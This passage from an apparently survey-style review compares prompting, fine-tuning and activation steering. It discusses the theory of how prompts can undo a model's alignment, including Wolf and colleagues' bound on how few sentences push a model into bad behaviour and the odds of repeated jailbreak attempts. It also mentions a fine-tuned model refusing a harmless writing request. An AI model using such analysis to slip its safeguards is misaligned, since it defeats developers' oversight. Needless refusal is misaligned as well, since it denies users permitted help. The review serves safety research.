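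Another objection is that a retrieved behaviour can be harmful. The web contains plenty of abuse and bad advice, and a model that has learned to predict such text can reproduce it. Petrov concludes from the experiment that, if prompts mostly bring out existing skills, people's success in getting harmful output from aligned models suggests that current alignment methods only mask those skills. On this view, retrieval is a problem for anyone who relies on fine-tuning to make a model safe, and it helps only developers who can clean the pretraining data well enough that the harmful skill never forms.

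Models both retrieve and learn, so for safety the useful question is how much of each to expect, and when. GPT-4, for example, switched from ordinary to altered addition between two and eight demonstrations, so a test with two would have been misleading about its behavior with eight. Existing theories of retrieval also leave out much of what deployed models read. Anwar and colleagues note that these theories explain learning from demonstrations, but models also respond to feedback during a conversation.

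Finally, people steer models well without any theory. Millière gives the example of Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, which told a *New York Times* reporter in early 2023 that it was in love with him and would like to be human. Microsoft added instructions to the system prompt, including "You must refuse to discuss life, existence, or sentience", and the chatbot's behaviour became much more acceptable. Whoever wrote that line did not need to know whether the model was retrieving or learning. Petrov recalls that businesses, some of them successful, grew up around carefully written prompts for other companies' models.

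This is a good reply to anyone who thinks steering must wait for a theory, but a weaker one to Anwar and colleagues, who are asking for evidence that a system is safe. Microsoft added its instructions only after the conversation had made the news, and Anthropic learned only after release that its line about shorter answers had hurt its models' coding.

### Millière's argument that the problem is intrinsic

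Anwar and colleagues treat in-context learning as something researchers might understand and then manage, while Millière argues that it makes alignment intrinsically hard. Language models are useful because they adapt to instructions and examples that their developers never saw, but the same ability makes them respond to instructions that the developers would reject. Fine-tuning makes harmful answers less likely but leaves the underlying abilities in place, so some contexts can still bring out harmful answers. A developer could prevent this by making the model less responsive to context, but that would make it much less useful.

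He adds that the usual aims of alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) conflict with one another. Refusing a risky request is unhelpful, and withholding knowledge can be dishonest, so a request can set one trained tendency against another.

Millière accepts that fine-tuning and system prompts work well in normal use and that chatbots rarely produce clearly harmful answers. He is concerned about people who try repeatedly to get one. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 5,000 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one success. He also concludes that a policy of keeping a model's weights private for safety, as companies sometimes do, does not prevent these attempts, because a person needs only ordinary access to the model to write a prompt.

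Millière uses mesa-optimisation to explain why prompts can undo alignment. He reasons that if reading demonstrations works like a temporary round of fine-tuning, it should be able to reverse the effects of earlier fine-tuning. This is the weakest part of his case, because there is little evidence that real language models do anything like gradient descent on their prompts. But his conclusion doesn't depend on it, since a model that only retrieves could also return to behaviour from its pretraining when the prompt cues it. If Millière is right, alignment is hard under both answers, so we would learn less about its difficulty from finding out which one is correct than the argument in steps suggests.

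### Can some prompt make a model do anything?

Millière's conclusion would be much stronger if, for every behaviour, there were a prompt that produced it. Anwar and colleagues observe that safeguarding a model completely might then be impossible. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved a version of this. In symbols, the property is

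$$\exists\,\theta \;\; \forall f \;\; \forall \varepsilon > 0 \;\; \exists\, p : \quad \sup_x \lVert g_\theta(p, x) - f(x) \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Here *g* is the network, *θ* its parameters, *p* the prompt, *x* the user's input and *f* the function the network should imitate. Because the parameters come first in the formula, one fixed network has to work for every function and every level of precision *ε*, and only the prompt may change.

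The proof uses attention as a lookup table. The prefix stores many possible inputs, each with its correct output. Attention compares the new input with the stored ones and returns the outputs of the closest. A finer table gives a smaller error but requires a longer prompt. A single attention head is enough for continuous functions of one input, while functions from sequences to sequences need more layers as the sequences get longer.

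Petrov had set out to prove the opposite. The first results showed that a prefix cannot change how an attention layer divides its attention among the user's tokens. This looked like a severe limit, but those tokens can still attend to the prefix, which turned out to be enough.

According to the thesis, the required length for sequences grows like ε to the power −(10 + 14*d* + 4*d*²), where ε is the error and *d* is the number of values that represent each token. With *d* = 1 and an error of 0.1, that is 10²⁸ tokens, ignoring constant factors, while the longest context windows hold around a million. The construction also needs parameters that the researchers chose by hand, and it ignores rounding errors and some standard parts of real transformers. Nobody knows whether ordinary training produces a network with this property.

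Later papers relax some of these conditions and add others. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shortens the prompts considerably, but only by replacing a function in the network's first layer with a specially designed one. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, showed that a single attention layer with random, untrained parameters can approximate a broad class of smooth functions when given the right "soft" prompt. Soft prompts are vectors fed straight into the network, which a person typing into a chatbot cannot supply. With the right one, the layer computes a weighted average of stored outputs, giving more weight to those whose inputs are closer to the new input.

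This result makes universality seem less worrying. A random network has learned nothing, so everything it does under such a prompt must come from the prompt, and anyone who could write that prompt would already have the answers. The safety concern is a short prompt that brings out a long and harmful behaviour, which is possible only if most of the behaviour is already in the model.

### How short a prompt could be enough

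Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, worked out a theory for that case. They treat a model as a mixture of two components, one well behaved and one badly behaved, with the bad one starting at a small weight *α*. As in the Bayesian account, a prompt changes the weights:

$$\frac{\text{weight of bad component}}{\text{weight of good component}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

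*P*₋(*s*) and *P*₊(*s*) are the probabilities of the prompt *s* under the bad and good components. The crucial assumption is that the two components stay distinguishable however long the text gets. Each sentence typical of the bad component then multiplies its odds by about *e* to the power *β* on average. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of the following length, in sentences, brings the model's average behaviour to within *ε* of a fixed bad level:

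$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

Take rudeness in a customer-service model, scored from −1 (rude) to 1 (polite), with *ε* = 0.1.

| Initial weight of the rude component | *β* | Sentences sufficient to make the model rude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 5 | 5 |
| 1 in a trillion | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in a trillion | 10 | 4 |

Making the rude component 10,000 times rarer adds only two sentences to the prompt, because the prompt's length depends on the logarithm of *α*. If the same training also makes rudeness more distinct from politeness, so that *β* doubles, the prompt can be shorter than before. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training on human preferences does this. They measured a *β* about five times larger in a model with such training than in one without it.

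The same approach shows that some common protections help, but none is absolute in the theory. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour lengthens the prompt needed to make the model misbehave, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. Choosing the best of 100 answers adds ln 100, or 4.6, inside the brackets, which lengthens the required prompt by less than one sentence when *β* is 5. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for the good component, so a user needs more text in total to make the model misbehave than in a single prompt.

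Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so the researchers used a version fine-tuned to behave badly in place of the bad component. The fitted values predicted that the model's behaviour on an agreeableness test would change after about three sentences, which was close to what happened. Adding a standard system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

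The theorem is narrower than it may seem. Any model can be written as a mixture of two components, but the theorem assumes that these components stay distinguishable at every prompt length. That is a much stronger claim, and the experiments checked it only on short prompts. An appendix extends the result to components that become harder to tell apart as the prompt grows, although the required prompt length then grows differently. The theory also assumes that every sentence has a true score for the behaviour, and its guarantee covers only the next sentence the model writes. It concerns a model without software that checks its answers before the user sees them.

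### Do models have to follow bad examples?

Wolf and colleagues' formula treats the text in a prompt as evidence of how the model itself will continue. A model need not treat all text that way. A content moderator reads abuse all day without becoming abusive, and a model could learn to treat a user's rude message as something to answer. Rude sentences from the user would then be only weak evidence of which component should write the reply.

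*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that harmful answers in the context led to broad misalignment, on questions they did not cover, mainly when the prompt presented them as behaviour to continue. The effect was smaller when the prompt presented them as evidence to consult, and it also varied with the model, the content and the apparent source of the message. This qualifies Millière's argument, because susceptible models do not simply absorb whatever they read, but it doesn't refute it, because the person writing the prompt can also change how the answers are presented.

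The trade-off may be less strict than Millière suggests. His argument implies that a model gets harder to misdirect only by getting worse at learning from context. But in Wei and colleagues' experiments with Flan-PaLM, instruction training made the model less likely to adopt swapped labels and better at learning invented ones. Labelling film reviews is very different from safety problems, and not every instruction-trained model resisted the swapped labels. Still, if developers can train these two abilities separately for labels, it is worth testing whether they can do the same for harmful behaviour.

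## Can a prompt alone make a base model behave as an assistant?

A good prompt can make a base model answer questions much as a chatbot does, but fine-tuned models are usually better, especially after the first exchange. Researchers who study this often use "alignment" to mean only that the model behaves like a helpful and polite assistant. That is a weaker standard than Anwar and colleagues' definition, which concerns what a model is trying to do.

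A base model often doesn't answer a question. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, explains that a question on a web page may be part of a list of related questions, so a model trained on web text may reasonably continue with more questions. To get an answer, the prompt has to make one the most likely continuation.

The results from 2021 to 2024 are dated, but some of them directly compare a prompted base model with a fine-tuned version of the same model.

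### Fourteen invented conversations

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, put a 4,600-word prompt in front of the user's text. It contained 14 fictional conversations between a person and an assistant that is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers had written it without much care, before any of the tests existed. The models were Anthropic's own, with up to 52 billion parameters.

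The researchers tested whether models favoured the better of two responses in about 200 pairs covering helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other behaviour. The prompt improved the scores, and larger models scored higher with it. Harmlessness scores also rose, although none of the 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request. The models must have learned to favour harmless responses in pretraining, as one would expect if the conversations cued a familiar kind of character.

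Small models wrote worse computer code with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code. Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have significant limits. They worried that a prompted model might only imitate the people in its training data, for example by implying that it can book a flight.

### Training the prompt into the weights

Fine-tuning the model on the prompt's text would avoid processing 4,600 extra words every time, but it has a different effect. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model given the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on the list doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text, because it has learned that such lists are common, not that the new text continues one.

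Askell and colleagues therefore proposed context distillation, which trains a model without the prompt to make the same predictions as the original model with it. The training minimises

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here *C* is the prompt, *X* is ordinary text, *p*₀ is the original model and *p*_θ is the model in training. *D*_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. Suppose only two words could come next. With the prompt, the original model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. The model in training starts at 10% and 90%. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9), or 1.36. If training moves the second model to 60% and 40%, the divergence falls to 0.09.

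Distillation worked about as well as the prompt on many of the tests, but not all. People who compared the two preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, so distillation may have lost a little quality. Anthropic used the method again in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Half of the text for distillation came from the pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Each Stack Exchange question became the user's message, and a top-rated answer became the assistant's.

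### Nine demonstrations for each question

For each question, Han used a search program to choose the most similar demonstrations from 9,716 stored questions with answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The program put an average of 9.4 demonstrations in the prompt for the 13-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 2. GPT-4 then judged whether the model's answers to 300 test questions were better than those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

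The base model won 11.4% of the comparisons without demonstrations and 78.4% with them. Meta's fine-tuned version of the same model won 84.1%. Randomly picked demonstrations raised the base model's win rate to 62.9%, which gave about three quarters of the full improvement. Most of the benefit therefore came from showing the model that it should answer questions, and the rest from showing it answers to similar questions.

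The method was unreliable when the demonstrations conflicted. When a user asked for a brutal insult with swearing, the model sometimes politely declined and sometimes swore. Two of the five closest demonstrations showed a refusal and three showed an ordinary answer, and Han suspected that this mixture caused the inconsistency.

### URIAL's three fixed demonstrations

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, showed that three demonstrations could be enough to make a base model behave as an assistant, even if they were the same for every question. Their method, URIAL, uses a 1,011-token prompt that starts with a system prompt adapted from Meta's, describing an assistant that is helpful, polite, honest and willing to refuse. The rest of the prompt is three questions with answers: one about renewable energy, one about how a detective can get a confession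 without violating the suspect's rights, and one about the best way to torture a friend who stole money.

The researchers wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT. An answer starts by engaging with the question, gives a numbered list of detailed points where appropriate, and ends with a friendly summary. The answer about torture comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests something constructive, rather than just refusing.

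Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 1,000 instructions. OpenAI's models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | Base model with a simple template | Base model with URIAL | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

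URIAL beat the fine-tuned versions of the two stronger base models. On Llama 2 7B, it also beat a version of Han's retrieval method, which scored 3.72. The style of the answers therefore mattered more than their similarity to the question. A different set of three demonstrations worked equally well on Mistral 7B.

Some of the fine-tuned models' errors suggest that fine-tuning had made them worse in some ways. Asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the fine-tuned Mistral model said no, while the base model with URIAL correctly identified the change to Meta. The fine-tuned Llama 2 70B refused to suggest a plot twist for a murder mystery. But Lin and colleagues did not recommend URIAL as a general replacement for fine-tuning, which they thought might still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

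### Does fine-tuning mostly change access?

These results support the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in their 2023 paper on the LIMA model. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which form of response to use with people. As evidence, they found that fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 good examples made it a strong assistant.

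In the retrieval view of fine-tuning, the base model already has a way of responding as an assistant, but it has a low prior probability. Demonstrations raise that probability for one conversation, while fine-tuning raises the prior permanently. If that were all fine-tuning did, a good enough prompt could replace it.

Lin and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned models token by token. They had a fine-tuned model answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the fine-tuned model's next token. With Llama 2 7B, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower mostly expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". It usually ranked factual tokens first, such as the name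 of a dog breed. The two models also differed less as the answer went on.

The comparison is weaker evidence than these percentages suggest, because the base model always had the fine-tuned model's answer so far, which works like a prompt. It shows that a base model can continue an assistant's answer after something else has started it. The few tokens that differ may also be the most important ones for safety. In a 200-token answer, about 16 tokens would fall outside the base model's top three, and if one of them is "cannot", it can turn the answer into a refusal.

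### A harder test

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a widely used set of questions that each have a follow-up. GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers also had access to GPT-4-Base through an OpenAI research programme.

| Model | URIAL, first turn | Fine-tuned, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Fine-tuned, second turn |
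|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Averaged over both turns, all nine base models scored lower with URIAL than their fine-tuned versions did, though the gap was only 0.09 points for Llama 2 70B. GPT-4-Base averaged 6.50 with URIAL, against 8.99 for the fine-tuned GPT-4. On the first turn, URIAL beat fine-tuning only for Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, the same two models on which it had done so in Lin and colleagues' tests. Their favourable result therefore depended partly on which models they chose.

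How much URIAL helped also depended on how the software picked tokens. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most probable token, after a penalty on tokens that had already appeared. With these settings, a later version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first turn without any demonstrations, and URIAL raised that only to 7.00. The fine-tuned model did about equally well under every setting the researchers tried, so its good answers depended less on the settings.

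### What more demonstrations add

Lin and colleagues found that eight demonstrations were no better overall than three. Zhao and colleagues tried many more, adding demonstrations from a high-quality dataset called SkillMix to the prompts of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. First-turn scores rose up to about 20 or 30 demonstrations, then levelled off below those of the fine-tuned models. With more than 100, Llama's score declined slightly.

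Second-turn scores fell as the researchers added demonstrations, and eventually dropped below those of the base model alone. Each demonstration had only one question and one answer, and the models seem to have copied that pattern instead of continuing the conversation. Adding a follow-up question and answer to each URIAL demonstration raised Llama's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. The best variation reached 6.71, still a point below the fine-tuned model.

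Choosing demonstrations carefully raised scores more than adding them at random. The researchers tried 100 candidates as a fourth demonstration and kept the best-scoring one, which raised Llama's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61. Adding two more raised it to 7.81. They chose the demonstrations using the MT-Bench questions themselves, which inflates these scores, but the new prompts also did better than URIAL on a second benchmark in most cases.

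Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the base models on the same examples they had used as demonstrations. For first-turn answers, prompting and fine-tuning were about equal on Mistral with up to 50 examples. On Llama, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match it. But the fine-tuned models did better than the prompted ones on second turns, although their training examples also had only one turn.

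### Which part of the prompt does the work

In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, removing in turn each part of URIAL's prompt, namely the format that marks who is speaking, the system prompt and the demonstrations. Demonstrations mattered most by far. The lowest score with them was 4.19 out of 5, from the 7B model, and the highest without them was 3.81, from the 70B model. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that URIAL's written rules made little difference once the prompt included demonstrations.

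Demonstrations can leave out the questions, but if they include them, the answers have to match. When Zhao and colleagues gave Mistral 7B the three URIAL answers without their questions, it scored 6.94, almost the same as with the full demonstrations (6.99). When they kept the questions but paired each with the wrong answer, the score fell to 5.04, well below the 6.52 it scored with no demonstrations. On Llama 3.1 8B with six demonstrations, mismatched answers lowered the score from 7.81 to 2.13.

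Min and colleagues found that random labels do little harm in classification, so this is a clear difference between the two kinds of task. A model doing only retrieval, in Pan and colleagues' sense, would give the same answer whether or not the questions matched. But the difference isn't firm evidence of task learning, because the mismatched prompt may have cued another familiar kind of text in which replies have nothing to do with the questions.

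How well a prompt can replace fine-tuning also depends on the task. The table shows some of Huang and colleagues' results for Llama 2 70B, using the prompt that did best in their earlier tests.

| Test | Base model alone | Base model with prompt | Meta's fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 42.2% | 33.4% | 29.4% |
| Using software tools | not reported | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| MT-Bench, average of both turns | 3.46 | 5.68 | 6.31 |
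| Following exact instructions | 30.9% | 33.9% | 45.5% |

The base model did best on factual questions, where only the first sentence of its response was checked for the right answer, so any rambling afterwards didn't affect its score. Prompting worked better than fine-tuning on tasks that relied on knowledge the model already had. Fine-tuning worked better in conversations and when an instruction set precise requirements.

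### What later models have shown

The pattern has held on somewhat newer models. In *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025) repeated the comparison on Lin and colleagues' test questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.45 with a simple prompt, 3.85 with URIAL and 4.62 after fine-tuning. On EuroLLM 9B, a European multilingual model, URIAL scored 4.27, almost matching fine-tuning at 4.29. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest that fine-tuning had a larger advantage on Llama because Meta had trained the fine-tuned Llama model on people's preferences between answers, while EuroLLM's developers had not done so with theirs.

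In Huang and colleagues' MT-Bench tests, the prompted 70B model beat versions that the researchers had fine-tuned on 1,000 or about 56,000 examples, but not Meta's own version, which had much more training. A prompt seems to do about as much as light fine-tuning. *RIDE* (2025) found that, with carefully restyled demonstrations, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.1 beat the fine-tuned version on three datasets, but URIAL had already done well on that model.

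Small models benefit less from prompts. Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.70 with URIAL and 4.20 after fine-tuning. With URIAL, 13.4% of its answers were unusable because they never ended or contained unrequested code. URIAL also did worse in Spanish and French than in English, while the fine-tuned models kept their quality.

These experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters. Companies seldom let outsiders use the base versions of their strongest models, so it is unclear how close a prompt could bring those models to a finished chatbot.

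### How much a base model needs to be told

The superficial alignment hypothesis was hard to test because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed to measure how much information someone has to add to a model before it does a task well:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

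*T* is the task, *δ* is the required score and *θ* is the model's weights. *P* is a program that can use the model, and its length includes any prompt, training data or extra weights it contains. The hypothesis is then that, for many hard tasks, a short program is enough to reach the required score once it can use a pretrained model.

A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of Olmo 3 32B, an open model, to 72.2% on school mathematics problems. Without a program, none of the three base models in the study exceeded 29.6%. Prompts worked best at the shortest lengths, but their gains were modest. Programs that fine-tuned the model on a small set of examples did better at medium lengths, and programs that carried extra weights did best at the longest. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 needed a program of about 600 kilobytes to reach its best mathematics score and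 one of about 3 megabytes for instruction following. After its developers had fine-tuned it, lengthening the program beyond about one kilobyte made hardly any difference.

These results favour a moderate version of the hypothesis. Pretraining made the high scores possible, since the same 7-billion-parameter network with random weights never got above 1.1% in mathematics. But a short prompt drew out only part of the pretrained model's ability, and fine-tuning made much more of it accessible. The lengths are upper limits, because a shorter program may exist. The developers' fine-tuning also included training data for both tests, which probably exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning.

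### Where the assistant comes from

If a prompt alone can make a base model behave as an assistant, the model must have learned that behaviour in pretraining. The Persona Selection Model, which *R$^2$A* (2026) attributes to Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), holds that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training and the context together determine which one it expresses. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports evidence for this. It identifies directions in a base model's activations that correspond to character traits and form early in pretraining. Adding these directions to the activations of the finished, fine-tuned model still changed its behaviour.

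More recent base models may also have read a lot of chatbot text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that training on other models' output cannot be ruled out for base models such as Llama and Mistral, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a cleaner example. This could partly explain why Llama 2 70B did well with a single URIAL demonstration, whereas Askell and colleagues' models did worse with one conversation than with 14, though the models and tests also differed in other ways. If chatbot text did help, success with a short prompt on a recent base model is weaker evidence that ordinary human text contains the assistant's behaviour.

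*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes putting the intended character into the pretraining data. Another model writes short first-person reflections on pretraining documents, following a written set of values, and the developers insert them into those documents after a special marker. Fine-tuning then only has to connect the assistant to a character that the model has already learned. This applies the retrieval view to steering by giving later training and prompts a good character to retrieve.

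### Distilling prompts today

Context distillation has become an active area of research again. Askell and colleagues trained on text from a fixed collection, and later versions often used answers written by the prompted model, called the teacher. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) explains that the model in training, called the student, may then start an answer in a way the teacher never would, and has no practice at continuing from there. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers itself without the prompt, and training moves its probability for each token toward the teacher's.

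*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used this to train system prompts into models that their developers had already fine-tuned. The table shows accuracy on 500 medical questions.

| Model | No prompt | Prompt | Distilled from the teacher's answers | Distilled on the student's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
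| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |

The distilled models did better than the same models with the prompt, although *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) had described the prompted model as the theoretical upper limit for context distillation. Training on many medical questions may make the distilled models more consistent than the prompted ones, but the scores do not show why they did better. With 500 questions, a difference of one or two points could be chance, but Llama 3.2 3B's ten-point gain over the prompt is too large for that.

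The on-policy method works less well when the prompt contains new facts. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that it was consistently weaker than training on the teacher's answers on two sets of questions about documents. The paper studies this problem with documents that match keys to random codes, which no model could know from pretraining. A student that has never seen a code will almost never write it, so its own answers give it little chance to learn the code from the teacher. By contrast, it already sometimes uses a polite tone or a numbered list. To address the problem, the paper's method switches between the two kinds of training from token to token, depending on how much the student's and the teacher's predictions differ.

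## How does prompting compare with changing activations or weights?

A well-written prompt is usually the best way to steer a model that already follows instructions. Activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs, can now produce some behaviours more strongly than a prompt, but it tends to damage the rest of the answer more. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects last without a prompt or vector, but models often use facts less flexibly when they learn them by fine-tuning than when they read them in a prompt.

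### Criteria for a comparison

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) rated ways of adapting a model on eight criteria, using other researchers' published results. The table describes some of these ratings in words. "Mixed" also covers cases with little evidence.

| Criterion | Prompt | Simple steering vector | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable results when the input varies | mixed | good | good |
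| Carries over to new settings | mixed | mixed | good |
| Leaves other behaviour alone | mixed | good | poor |
| Computing cost | good | good | poor |
| Amount of data needed | good | good | poor |
| Combines with other changes | good | mixed | poor |
| Easy to use | good | mixed | poor |
| Easy to undo | good | good | poor |

The ratings on cost and reversibility are hard to dispute. A developer can switch off a steering vector as easily as a prompt, but has to restore a saved copy of the model to undo fine-tuning of all the parameters. LoRA, a lighter kind of fine-tuning, trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the originals unchanged, so developers can remove it too.

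The ratings for stability and for leaving other behaviour unchanged are less certain. Ostermann and colleagues call their assessments indicative rather than definitive, and their good rating for the stability of steering vectors comes from tests on data similar to the data used to produce the vectors. Prompts have mostly done better than steering vectors in experiments that gave both the same tests.

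The eight criteria leave out who can make the change. Anyone who can use a model can prompt it, but activation steering requires running the model on one's own computers or the cooperation of whoever does. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds that the right layer and direction depend on the model's architecture, so they have to be found again for each new model.

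The criteria also don't cover whether a person can read the change. A vector of thousands of numbers is hardly more readable than an update to billions of parameters. The vector does have a label, because somebody chose the examples used to compute it, but only tests can show whether the label is right.

### Making a steering vector

The simplest steering vectors are differences between averages. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which showed the behaviour they wanted to control. One question tells the model that people would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents. Saying yes counts as accepting correction from people. The researchers ran the model twice on each question, once with each answer letter at the end, and recorded the activations at that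 letter in one layer. They then averaged the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-) \in D} \big[ a_L(p, c_+) - a_L(p, c_-) \big]$$

*D* is the set of questions, *p* is a question, *c*₊ and *c*₋ are the two answer letters, and *a*_L gives the activations in layer *L*. Suppose there are two questions and the activations consist of two numbers. On the first question, they are (3, 1) with the intended answer and (1, 0) with the other, a difference of (2, 1). On the second, they are (2, 4) and (0, 5), a difference of (2, −1). The average difference is (2, 0). The changes in the second number cancel, so the vector keeps only what the intended answers have in common.

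The researchers steered the model by multiplying the vector by a chosen strength and adding it to the activations at every token after the user's prompt. A negative strength pushes the model in the opposite direction. Todd and colleagues' function vectors are similar, but they come from demonstrations of a task.

On Llama 2 13B, adding a vector for accepting correction to the activations raised the average probability of the matching answer from 57% to 83%. A system prompt asking for the same behaviour raised it to 79%, and the two together raised it to 93%. For refusal, the vector reached 86% and the prompt 95%. The vector for flattering the user did not increase flattery, which went from 63% to 60%. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Adding a vector with a large multiplier made the model's writing worse.

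Panickssery and colleagues compared their vectors with system prompts rather than demonstrations because demonstrations had steered these behaviours less well in early trials. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in base models, where demonstrations mattered most. Llama 2's chat models were trained to follow system prompts, which may explain the difference.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the method does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present. If a steering vector is just strong enough to make the model refuse a borderline request, the method adds the same vector to a request the model would have refused anyway.

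### AxBench

Researchers had mostly tested steering vectors on a few behaviours at a time. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. Each model had to answer an ordinary instruction while bringing in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model then scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: expression of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency.

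The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on any one of them lowers it sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1), or 1.5. A fluent answer about the bridge that doesn't address the request for a bread recipe gets 2, 2 and 0, for an overall score of 0.

| Method | What it changes | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | input | 0.71 | 1.07 |
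| LoReFT | activations, by a learned edit | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | weights | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | activations, by one learned vector | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | activations | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The table averages the two layers of each model. Prompting matched the best alternative on the smaller model and did much better on the larger one. The comparison favored the vectors, because the researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept and kept the best, while a prompt has no strength to adjust. The fine-tuning methods had only 72 examples per concept, and the researchers had the resources to test full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts, so the benchmark is weaker evidence of what a large fine-tuning effort could do.

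Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn, without labelled examples, to break activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. An automatic process then labels each feature. Wu and colleagues concede that these labels often describe single words rather than broader ideas, which partly explains the poor scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA on AxBench if people use labelled data to choose and name the features. But LoRA was well behind prompting on the larger model, so prompting still comes first.

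AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text, with quite different results. Difference-of-means vectors were among the best detectors, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A linear probe, a classifier trained on the activations, also scored 0.94, but it scored only 0.10 out of 2 when used as a steering vector. A direction in the activations can therefore reliably indicate a concept and still be nearly useless for producing it.

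### What a prompt does to the activations

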